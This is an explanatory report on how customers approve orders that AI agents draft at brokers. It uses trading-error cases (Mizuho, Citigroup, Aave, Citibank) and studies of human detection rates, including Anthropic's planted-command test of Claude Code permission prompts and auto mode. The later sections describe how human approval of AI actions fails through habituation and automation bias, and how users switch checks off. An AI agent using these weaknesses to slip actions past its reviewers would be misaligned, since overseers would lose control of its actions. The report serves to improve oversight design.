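Some requests produce a basket, a group of orders that the customer could approve with one click. Interactive Brokers' sample prompts for trimming large holdings and for making equal-sized purchases can both produce one, although its customers submit each order separately. A broker that lets customers approve a whole basket at once has to decide what that approval covers.

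The Central Bank of Malta asked the EBA whether an approval code for a batch of payments had to be linked to every payee, since one file might contain thousands of account numbers. The EBA answered yes in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, and said that changing, adding or deleting even one account number has to invalidate the code. A securities basket should work the same way. If trading stops in one of the stocks, the customer has to approve the new basket before the agent replaces that stock with another.

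For a batch of payments, the payment rule requires the code to match the total amount and the list of payees. Read literally, it doesn't fix how much each payee receives. Suppose a customer approves five share purchases of $1,000 each. Under the same rule, an agent could put $4,600 into one stock and $100 into each of the others, and the approval would still be valid. The fingerprint for a batch of trades therefore has to include every field of every order.

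Customers also need to see what is in the basket. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that payers must be able to check the full list of payees if they want to, but this doesn't show that they did. A screen with "40 orders, $50,000" and a link to the details would probably meet a similar standard for securities, although many customers would never open the link. It would be better to show the list on the same screen, with the largest orders first, and let the customer remove any of them before approving the rest.

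The orders in a basket may depend on one another. Suppose a customer approves selling $5,000 of Apple shares to buy $5,000 of other stocks. The sale might not fill because its limit price is too high, and in a margin account the purchases could go ahead anyway with borrowed money. Every order would match what the customer approved, but the customer would own $5,000 more in stocks than they intended and owe the broker that amount. The review should state whether the purchases wait for the sale, and the broker's software must enforce that condition.

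## Wrong orders that people confirmed

Linking an approval to a stored order ensures that the order sent to the market is the one the customer approved, but it doesn't help when the customer approves the wrong thing. Four well-documented cases show how this happens: one from a Japanese brokerage, one from a crypto lending site and two from Citigroup.

These cases show what people do when they have a wrong order in front of them and can still stop it, which is much the same whoever prepared the order. They can't show how often an AI gets an order wrong, because people, not AI, prepared all three orders and the one bank payment.

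In three of the cases, the person who confirmed the order had also entered it, whereas a customer reviewing an AI's draft sees it for the first time. That may make a mistake easier to spot, but the customer never worked out the figures and may have only a rough idea of what they should be.

### One share of J-Com

On 8 December 2005, a client of Mizuho Securities, a brokerage in Tokyo, wanted to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company whose shares began trading that morning, for ¥610,000 (then about $5,000). A Mizuho employee swapped the numbers and offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. That was 42 times J-Com's total of about 14,500 shares.

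Mizuho's system displayed a warning that the price was outside the permitted range. The employee ignored it, reportedly because such warnings appeared often. No second person had to approve the order. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's system accepted the order and treated the ¥1 price as ¥572,000, the lowest price allowed that day.

Mizuho noticed within minutes and tried several times to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's software prevented it. The firm then bought back as many shares as it could, but still owed other investors about 96,000 shares that it could not deliver. The clearing house made it pay them ¥912,000 in cash for each one. Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion, more than $300 million. A Tokyo court later ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion of that loss for failing to halt trading.

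### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company also entered a number in the wrong field. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the order almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, adds details about the warnings.

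A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets wasn't working that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

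The trader checked the order's value in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so the order appeared to be right. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them were for hard blocks, which are limits a trader can't override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could either override the soft warnings or cancel everything. The system didn't make the trader scroll down first, and the trader overrode the soft warnings without reading to the end of the list.

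The most important warning was at the bottom of the list. London had a soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole basket, and this basket was worth thousands of times that. But the warning depended on the same missing price, so it showed only a message that the system couldn't find a value. Even a trader who read all 711 lines would not have seen the total there.

Reading a few lines might have been enough to catch the error, though. Most of the soft warnings were about orders in individual stocks that exceeded $50 million or 30% of the stock's normal daily volume. A $58 million basket of 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock, so even one warning about a $50 million order in a single stock should have made the error obvious.

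After the override, a second box titled "Final Trade Confirmation" showed the number of orders left, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total was correct for those orders and more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, but the trader clicked OK.

Neither notice gives a reason. I can only speculate, but most likely the trader had already seen the expected number and dismissed one box, so the next box felt like a formality.

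The automatic limits stopped far more than the trader did:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading software on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading software after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
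| Never suspended | 42 | About $25 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

Some of this was luck. The seven rejected orders failed because data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. Only a small part of the confirmed amount was sold because the trading software was spreading the orders over the whole day.

The teams that monitored for such orders didn't stop this one. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its email went out 20 minutes after the trader had canceled. The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m., when a separate risk system showed an unexpected, fast-growing $800 million bet against European shares. Canceling took several attempts, and the order ended at 9:10, about 14 minutes after it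 was sent.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European index. The two regulators fined the company a total of £61.6 million, partly for weaknesses that went back years.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had not. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have canceled every order in the basket. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident.

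### $50 million for $36,000

As far as anyone knows, the user in the third case entered the trade they wanted. On 12 March 2026, someone with about $50.4 million on deposit at Aave, a crypto lending service, used its website to swap the deposit into AAVE, the service's own token. The deposit was in USDT, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar. The site passed the order to CoW Swap, where competing firms called solvers look for ways to fill orders. The user received AAVE worth about $36,000.

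Both companies published accounts two days later, and The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares them. The accounts agree on the main facts. The last part of the order went through a trading pool that held only about $73,000. The price in such a pool rises as a buyer empties it. The 500-share purchase had the same problem on a far smaller scale when it ran out of shares offered at low prices. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, an article on an anonymous crypto site, reports that the pool held 331.63 AAVE and that the user got 327.24.

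Aave says its site displayed "High price impact (99.9%)", meaning the order itself would worsen the price by that much. The user also had to tick a box accepting a possible loss of the entire value. According to Aave's internal records, someone ticked it on a phone. In *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, yyctrader reports that Aave stresses the quoted price was already 99.9% below market value before the swap ran. By Aave's account, nothing went wrong between the display of the quote and the execution of the trade, and the user could see the loss in advance.

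Accounts differ on what else the screen showed. Flashbots, a crypto research group, lists an article by a critic named Ehsan, who claims that Aave displayed a good quote and then sent a much worse order. This contradicts Aave's account, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

Sources also disagree about the quote. An Aave engineer in DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* puts it at fewer than 140 AAVE, while CoW puts it at about 329. CoW's figure fits the order better. Rekt reports that the order's minimum was 324.94 AAVE and its tolerance for price changes was 1.21%, and 329 less 1.21% is about 325.

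The order had a price limit, and the user received 0.7% more than the minimum. But the software had calculated the limit from a terrible quote, so it protected the user only against an even worse price.

CoW's account is more critical of the software. Some solvers offered quotes worth $5 million to $6 million, but an outdated setting rejected them. A solver with a better route then won two auctions in a row but never carried out the trade. These failures probably matter less than they seem to, because Rekt reports that CoW said the rejected route would have failed anyway. Even the best quotes meant losing about 90%, so the sensible choice was not to trade at any of these prices.

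Only the user confirmed the swap, and nothing stopped it. By 15 March the user had not contacted either company, so it is unclear whether they misread the warning, ignored it or never took it in. The user lost almost all of the $50.4 million. Talos' *State of the Network* traces most of the loss to the small pool, and much of the money went to automated traders and to the firm that assembled that block of transactions. Aave offered to return its fee of $110,368.

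Marc Zeller, whose group was leaving Aave after a long dispute, claimed that an earlier version of the site had refused trades with losses above roughly 30%. Aave added a similar limit after the loss, and its site now blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user first turns off the protection in the settings.

### Three approvers at Citibank

Adding another reviewer does not always prevent such mistakes. Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, had three people approve a payment on 11 August 2020 and still sent out almost $900 million by mistake. This account comes from Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 opinion in the suit Citibank brought in federal court in New York to get the money back.

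Citibank, which handled the payments on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its loan software required staff to enter this as a full repayment of the loan, then direct the principal (the borrowed money) to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank.

To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the internal account's number in three fields, labelled "Principal", "Front" and "Fund". A contractor in India filled in only "Principal". A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Citibank's written instructions called for all three fields, but the two contractors and the manager believed one was enough. The manager noted in his approval that the principal was going to the internal account.

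Before the payment went out, the software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning would also have been true of the correct payment, since the $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave. It didn't give an amount, so it couldn't help anyone notice that almost $900 million was about to go out instead.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could, because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due yet, which allowed Citibank to recover the rest. The mistake therefore cost Citibank far less than the amount it sent, but only after two years of litigation.

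Three reviewers can be much safer than one if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each misses one wrong payment in five, all three will miss the same payment less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). But if they share a false belief about what a field does, the second and third reviewers add almost no protection. At Citibank, each person checked the entry against the same wrong idea of what it should look like.

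The same thing could easily happen with an AI-prepared order. A second AI that checks the first may repeat its misreading, especially if it sees the same conversation. An extra reviewer, like the signers at Bybit, needs a separate source of information, such as the broker's own calculation of how much money will leave the account.

### Which mistakes a better screen could have caught

The four approvals failed for different reasons, and a better screen would have helped with some much more than others:

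| Case | What the person meant to approve | What they confirmed | Why the approval failed | Would a better screen have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | Selling 1 share at ¥610,000 | Selling 610,000 shares at ¥1 | The warning was about the price and left out the impossible quantity | Probably |
| Citigroup | Selling $58 million of shares | Selling $196 billion of shares | The size was buried among 711 warnings, then shown and accepted | Perhaps |
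| Aave | Swapping $50.4 million into AAVE, at an unknown expected price | The same swap at a loss of more than 99% | The user accepted a clear warning | Perhaps, but a block was safer |
| Citibank | Paying $7.8 million in interest | Paying out almost $900 million | Three reviewers misunderstood the same fields | Very probably |

Citibank's screen is the easiest to fix. It showed the settings that staff had entered, but they needed to know what those settings would do. A message such as "$7.8 million in interest and the full principal will leave the bank" would have contradicted what all three believed, even if none of them knew what "Front" meant.

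In Mizuho's case, showing the order's total value, calculated as price times quantity, would have made things worse. One share at ¥610,000 and 610,000 shares at ¥1 both total ¥610,000, so the order review would have displayed exactly the value the employee expected, even with the price and quantity swapped.

An AI could make the same swap of price and quantity in the Bank of America order, drafting 50.5 shares at $198 instead of 198 shares at $50.50. Both orders come to $9,999. But with the shares trading near $50.50, the swapped order would fill at about that price and cost about $2,550, leaving the customer with roughly a quarter of the shares they wanted.

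The order review therefore has to calculate the order's value from the current market price as well as from the limit price. At ¥610,000 a share, Mizuho's order was worth about ¥372 billion, which is hard to mistake for the price of one share. Comparing the quantity with the number of shares that exist would also help.

Citigroup's check failed for a similar reason. Its system used −1 for the missing price, so the value field repeated the mistaken quantity with a minus sign. A made-up number is worse than an empty field because people will use it to check their work. If a price is unavailable, the review should say so instead of showing a total, and the broker should hold the order until it has a price.

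The FCA criticized Citigroup for putting every kind of warning into one pop-up and letting traders dismiss it unread. One line with the basket's true value would have been far more useful than 711 lines without it. But the final confirmation box was already short and showed the right total, and the trader approved it anyway, so it's hard to be confident that a better pop-up would have stopped the order.

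One advantage of AI-prepared orders is that the customer's request can put the intended amount in writing, as in "$10,000 of Bank of America." The Citigroup trader's intention to sell $58 million wasn't written anywhere the order system could read. If the AI program passes the customer's request to the broker unchanged, the broker's software can compare it with the order and flag a draft worth $99,990. This wouldn't catch every misreading, but it would catch many errors of size without relying on anyone to notice them.

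The Aave warning could also have been clearer. "Price impact" is a technical term, and "You will pay $50.4 million and receive about $36,000" is much harder to misunderstand. But the user had also accepted, in fairly plain words, that they could lose everything, and a person who taps through that may tap through a clearer warning too. CoW itself called a checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M".

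A block at 25% would have stopped the swap even if the user had read nothing. It would also have stopped swaps at the best available quotes, which meant losing about 90%. CoW argues that users should have the choice because someone may need to sell at an awful price during a crash. That's a fair point, and Aave's new setting allows for it. The user has to leave the trade, find the protection in the settings and turn it off, which is much harder to do by accident than ticking a box.

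## How often people catch errors when asked to approve

The detection rate is the share of wrong orders that a reviewer stops. It is a better measure of how often approval fails than famous cases such as Citigroup's $444 billion basket, because nobody investigates the orders that a careful reviewer stopped.

Suppose an AI prepares 1,000 orders and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones stops 12 and lets 8 through. Reviewers also reject some correct orders. If this one rejects 1% of the 980 correct orders, or about 10, the reviewer approves 978 orders. Eight of those, or 0.8%, are wrong, compared with 2% if nobody had checked.

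Brokers can easily count how many orders a customer approves, but that number says very little about the customer's care:

| Reviewer | Orders approved | Wrong orders stopped, out of 20 | Approved orders that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 20 | 0% |
| Stops 60% of wrong orders, rejects 1% of correct ones | 97.8% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Rejects 2% of orders at random | 98% | 0.4 on average | 2% |
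| Never reads anything | 100% | 0 | 2% |

If 2% of orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and so does a reviewer who rejects 2% at random. If the AI improves so that only one order in 1,000 is wrong, the perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, almost the same rate as someone who approves every order without reading it.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, someone has to plant incorrect orders among real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. The planted orders have to resemble real mistakes, and the broker has to keep them from reaching the market even if the customer approves them. An order for the ticker FORD instead of Ford Motor is much harder to spot than an order for a billion shares, so a test with only absurd orders would overstate how often reviewers catch real mistakes.

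A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer stops 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The rate also treats all errors equally, so the eight missed errors could be trivial or could include the most expensive one.

### Adding a second reviewer

If a second person with the same 60% detection rate independently checks everything the first one approved, they stop 4.8 of the remaining 8 errors on average, and 3.2 get through. If the second person trusts the first, all 8 get through.

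A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. If each relies on the other a little and both detection rates fall to 40%, 7.2 of the 20 errors get through, even if the two never discuss an order. That's barely better than one careful reviewer, and the customer has to wait for two approvals. If each reviewer rejects 1% of correct orders, two reviewers also block about 20 correct orders, compared with 10 for one reviewer.

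### An experiment with planted commands

The largest recent test with planted errors comes from software development. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks the user for permission before it runs a command on their computer. A command might list files or delete them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

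Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, about 17 of the 20 wrong orders in the earlier example would get through.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software decides whether each action is safe enough to run. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, far more than the human testers did. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped only 6. They should have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Adding a person to the software would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

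There are three reasons to treat the 13.6% catch rate with caution. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own software, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they got tired. Still, even if users working on their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would miss more than half of them.

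Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the sessions and people using different modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What happens as users gain experience

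Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article from Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already called the problem "approval fatigue".

The planted command is much better evidence of whether users are careless than the 97% approval rate, which doesn't prove that they are. If at least 97% of the commands are safe, which seems likely, a user who reads every one could approve just as many. The same reasoning applies to the 98% in the table.

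Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, even though they approve nearly every command. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. When users review a plan, they are deciding what they want done, while a permission prompt interrupts work they have already requested. An order review resembles both, because the customer has already asked for the trade but the AI may have chosen important parts of it.

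Many users eventually stop approving actions one at a time. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber reports that the share rose to more than 40% by the time users had completed about 750 sessions.

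This could mean that users learn to trust the agent. A simpler explanation for part of it is that some users may have wanted to turn off approval requests from the start and only later found the setting. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Users who stop approving each action can still oversee the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, especially when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Watching the agent and stepping in when needed can be sensible for programming, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of the code. It works less well for trading, where the order may fill before the customer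 notices a problem.

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A customer who selects "always" for a broker's order tool makes a similar choice.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many customers may soon use it without choosing to. At brokers such as tastytrade, where a prompt in the AI program may be the only check by a person, software would then decide whether to approve an order.

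Auto mode looks for irreversible actions, which would include any trade that fills, and checks whether an action fits what the user wanted. It might therefore catch an order for 1,980 shares when the customer asked for 198. But Anthropic's published results come from Claude Code and don't show how often it would catch such errors in stock orders.

### Why people stop looking at a familiar screen

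Habituation is the decline in a person's attention to a prompt as they keep seeing it. Most of the research concerns security warnings, such as a message that a website may be unsafe.

People start to habituate to a warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people and tracked the mouse movements of another 80. Both groups habituated more slowly to warnings whose appearance kept changing.

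These measurements show how much attention people paid, but not whether they made worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied both attention and decisions in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

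The researchers then tested decisions in ordinary life. For three weeks, 102 students chose three apps each weekday from an online store and installed them on their own phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

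At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%, while those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%.

The students became less careful even though they saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average. An active trader could easily approve that many orders. The students still cared about the permissions, rating their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 in a survey at the end. Convenience may explain some of the decline, though, because a student who rejected an app had to find another one to review.

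People can also miss a change in the text when the layout is familiar. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed right away when its content changed. In an order review, a customer who has approved "Buy 198 BAC" several times could similarly miss that the next order is for 1,980.

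People can even become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 online participants sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click through a small notice reporting their score. At some point, a security warning appeared in place of the notice.

One of these warnings asked for access to the person's location and looked much like the score notices. About 25% of people clicked through it when it was the first message they saw, compared with about 46% after 14 score notices. Warnings that looked very different from the notices showed no such increase. To check whether people were tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw it after 14 notices didn't respond significantly faster than people who saw it first,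 so tiredness probably wasn't the cause.

A later paper, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds three experiments, two of them in everyday settings, and again finds that habituation carries over between messages that look alike. In a brokerage app, customers could easily get used to dismissing both the order review and the "Your order has filled" messages if they all have the same layout and button.

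### Not reading, not understanding and deferring

When a customer approves a wrong order, there are three quite different explanations. Suppose a customer owns a USO call option and asks an agent to sell it. The agent drafts "Sell to open 1 USO call", which would create a new obligation instead of closing the position. The customer might approve it because:

- They didn't read the review.
- They read it but didn't know what "to open" meant.
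- They understood it and thought it was odd, but assumed the AI had a good reason.

The last explanation is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. This bias can also lead to the first, because someone who trusts the AI sees less need to read.

The broker sees the same click whether a customer didn't read the order, didn't understand it or deferred to the AI, so it needs other ways to find the reason. It could ask customers right after approval what they had approved, which would identify those who didn't read the order. Asking what they would own or owe after the trade would test whether they understood it. To test for deference to the AI, a researcher could show two groups the same orders, some of them wrong, and tell only one group that an AI had prepared them. If that group approved more of the wrong orders, the AI label was probably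 the reason.

Anthropic's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command presumably never read it, while others may have read it and trusted Claude. The students in the app study had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions, so their decline probably wasn't due to a lack of understanding.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides better evidence about understanding, and one of its tasks is close to a trade. In the study, 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

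In the currency task, the assistant had to make two exchanges, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and then selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both under a single main step, but the assistant could perform only one action per main step, so it made the first exchange and skipped the second.

Most participants trusted the plan anyway. Among those who couldn't edit it, only 20% of those who could approve each action distrusted it, compared with 11% of those who had no control over the actions. Even when participants could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% ended up with both exchanges.

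People could have missed the problem even if they read every word. The text showed both exchanges, but to see the error, they had to remember from the tutorial that each main step produced only one action. Otherwise, they could have expected two exchanges.

More people became suspicious once the assistant had acted, when 44% to 48% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan distrusted the outcome. The missing exchange was probably easier to notice in a list of actions than in a plan that seemed to include it, which is another reason to build the order review from the stored order. In this experiment, though, the people who became suspicious at that point could no longer add the missing step.

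In a travel task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With automatic execution, only 3% to 6% of the trips were right. Letting participants check each action raised this to 22% to 23%, which still left more than three-quarters of the trips wrong.

Participants did worse when they could edit a plan that was already correct. In a task about setting alarms, 89% to 95% of results were right if participants had to leave the assistant's plan alone, but 75% to 82% if they could edit it. Over all six tasks, participants' corrections and mistakes almost canceled out, so those with full control got 56% right, compared with 54% for those with none.

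One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." He et al. think this is a large part of the problem, because the AI's plans were neatly organized and covered most of what people had asked for. They cite fact-checking research in which people relied too much on an AI that was wrong but gave convincing explanations. In their own study, people who knew more about digital assistants and people who tended to trust technology were slightly worse at judging whether the outcome was correct.

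The study's assistant used GPT-3.5, which is several generations out of date. A current model would probably handle two currency exchanges correctly, so the study can't show how often today's agents make such mistakes. Its results about people may be less dated, since newer models write even more convincing plans.

### A robo-adviser that waits for the investor

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) is the closest study of real investing. It examines a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments, which an investment firm had introduced in a large set of employee savings plans. The program proposed a mix of investments and alerted investors when their portfolios drifted too far from it. Investors could follow the proposals or ignore them.

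Investors who used the service paid more attention to their savings and traded more. After an alert, they stayed closer to their target mix and earned higher returns. *Do robots make us better investors?* (TSE Reflect, 2025), published by the Toulouse School of Economics, where Bianchi works, adds that investors who rebalanced typically did what the robo-adviser proposed. Fully automatic rebalancing would have produced only slightly higher returns.

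The researchers looked at whether investors acted on the proposals and how their portfolios performed. They didn't plant any bad proposals to see who would reject them, so the results don't show how well investors catch errors. If the proposals were generally sound, an investor who checked each one carefully would have ended up with much the same portfolio as one who accepted them all without reading.

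The small gap in returns therefore shows that asking for approval didn't cost these investors much, but not that their approval protected them. Errors also differ between the two kinds of product. A robo-adviser recommends a portfolio according to set rules, while a chat assistant has to work out what a customer meant by "sell half my Alphabet".

### Would people do better with trades?

None of these studies had brokerage customers review AI-prepared orders that contained known errors. The currency exchanges in the study by He and colleagues come closest, but they were simulated and the error was unusual. Any estimate of how often customers catch errors in real trades is therefore a guess.

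Customers will probably do better than Anthropic's testers, because the money is theirs and they usually asked for the trade a minute earlier, so they can compare the order with their request. Someone who has just typed "$10,000 of Bank of America" needs no special knowledge to see that $99,990 is wrong. Most customers also approve far fewer trades than a programmer approves commands, and Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers after a break.

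Other differences make errors in trades harder to catch. A command that deletes someone's files is dangerous whatever that person was trying to do, and a reviewer can see this from the command alone. But many wrong orders are reasonable trades that the customer didn't ask for. The mistaken Alphabet sale, for example, doesn't look suspicious on its own. The students in the app study also had an easier task because they were given a fixed list of four things to reject, and about a third of the screens they saw contained one.

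The percentages from these studies therefore shouldn't be used directly to estimate how often people catch errors in trades. The effect of repetition is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with brain scans, phone apps and probably coding agents. Interactive Brokers requires only ten approvals for Autonomous Trading, and those first ten may be the most careful a customer ever makes.

Even a reviewer who misses most errors can be worth having. Suppose a wrong order costs $500 on average (a made-up figure) and a review takes 20 seconds. If 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong and the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the reviewer spends about five and a half hours and saves about $1,360, or roughly $245 an hour. If only one order in 1,000 is wrong, the saving falls to about $12 an hour, and many people would reasonably decide that the review isn't worth their time. The value of the same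 review therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes.

Approval also gives customers a chance to change their minds. The arithmetic at the start counts every rejection of a correctly drafted order as a mistake, but someone who sees "$10,000" on the screen may realize they don't want to spend that much on one bank. The robo-adviser's alerts show that a message can change what investors do, but those alerts encouraged people to trade, which leaves open whether an order review leads many people to drop bad trades. A broker could test this by showing the review to a random half of its customers and comparing how many orders each half completes.

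## Asking about fewer orders and setting fixed limits

People read order reviews less carefully as they see more of them, so a broker may catch more mistakes by asking about fewer orders. Suppose again that an AI prepares 1,000 orders and 20 of them are wrong. A customer who has to approve all 1,000 soon stops reading closely and catches 20% of the wrong ones, or 4. Suppose instead that software picks out 100 unusual orders for the customer to review, and 15 of them are wrong. If the customer catches 60% of the wrong ones, or 9, more than twice as many mistakes are caught.

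These figures are made up, and selective approval works better only if fewer prompts make people more careful. In this example, the customer has to catch more than 27% of the flagged errors (4 out of 15) to do better than under the old system. That seems achievable, because about one prompt in seven concerns a real error, up from one in fifty.

The other 5 wrong orders go through without anyone seeing them. To limit the damage from those and from the wrong orders the customer approves, a broker needs fixed limits, which are rules that software enforces whether or not anyone reads the review.

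### Which orders to ask about

A broker could ask for approval whenever an order meets one of these conditions. The thresholds are only examples.

| Ask when | Possible threshold | Mistake it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| The order is large for the account | More than 20% of the account's value | 1,980 Bank of America shares instead of 198, in a $100,000 account |
| The instrument is new to the customer | No earlier trade in it | Forward Industries (FORD) instead of Ford Motor |
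| The order type or direction is new | First short sale, or first option sold to open | "Sell to open 1 USO call" when the customer wanted to close a position |
| The price is far from the market | Limit more than 5% from the current quote | 50.5 Bank of America shares at $198, with price and quantity swapped |
| The order departs from the customer's words | Value more than 2% away from the amount requested | An order for $99,990 after a request for $10,000 |

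None of these rules would flag the mistaken Alphabet sale. It was worth only $3,600, the customer already owned the shares, and selling 12 of the 24 fits the instruction to "sell half". The broker would need another rule, such as asking whenever the customer holds the company in more than one account or share class, and it already has the information to do this.

The comparison with the customer's words is probably the most useful but also the hardest to build. It works only if the AI program sends the broker the customer's exact words, and even then, a request like "trim my tech stocks" contains no number to compare.

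Some rules produce many prompts in a short time. A customer who asks an agent to build a portfolio of 30 stocks would get 30 "new instrument" prompts in one afternoon, and would probably stop reading by the tenth. One list of all 30 orders would work better. A percentage threshold can also be too strict for small accounts, because a single $250 share is 25% of a $1,000 account. Exempting orders under, say, $500 would fix that.

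The broker's software, not the agent, should apply these rules, because an agent that has misread a request may not flag the resulting order as unusual.

Current products mostly require customers to approve either every order or none. Interactive Brokers' customers approve every AI-drafted order unless they use Autonomous Trading, where they approve none, and Robinhood's approvals setting is either on or off. A customer who gets tired of approving $50 purchases and turns approval off therefore loses it for $5,000 purchases too.

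### Screens that make the customer think

Once the broker has decided to ask, it can design the screen so that approving takes some thought. The simplest way is to put the request beside the order:

- **You wrote:** "buy $10,000 of Bank of America"
- **The order:** buy 1,980 shares, about $99,990

Showing the customer's request beside the order takes the customer almost no time to check and makes errors in order size hard to miss. It doesn't help with ambiguity, because "sell half my Alphabet" would seem to match even the wrong sale. It also helps less with a standing permission, where the customer may have written the request months ago.

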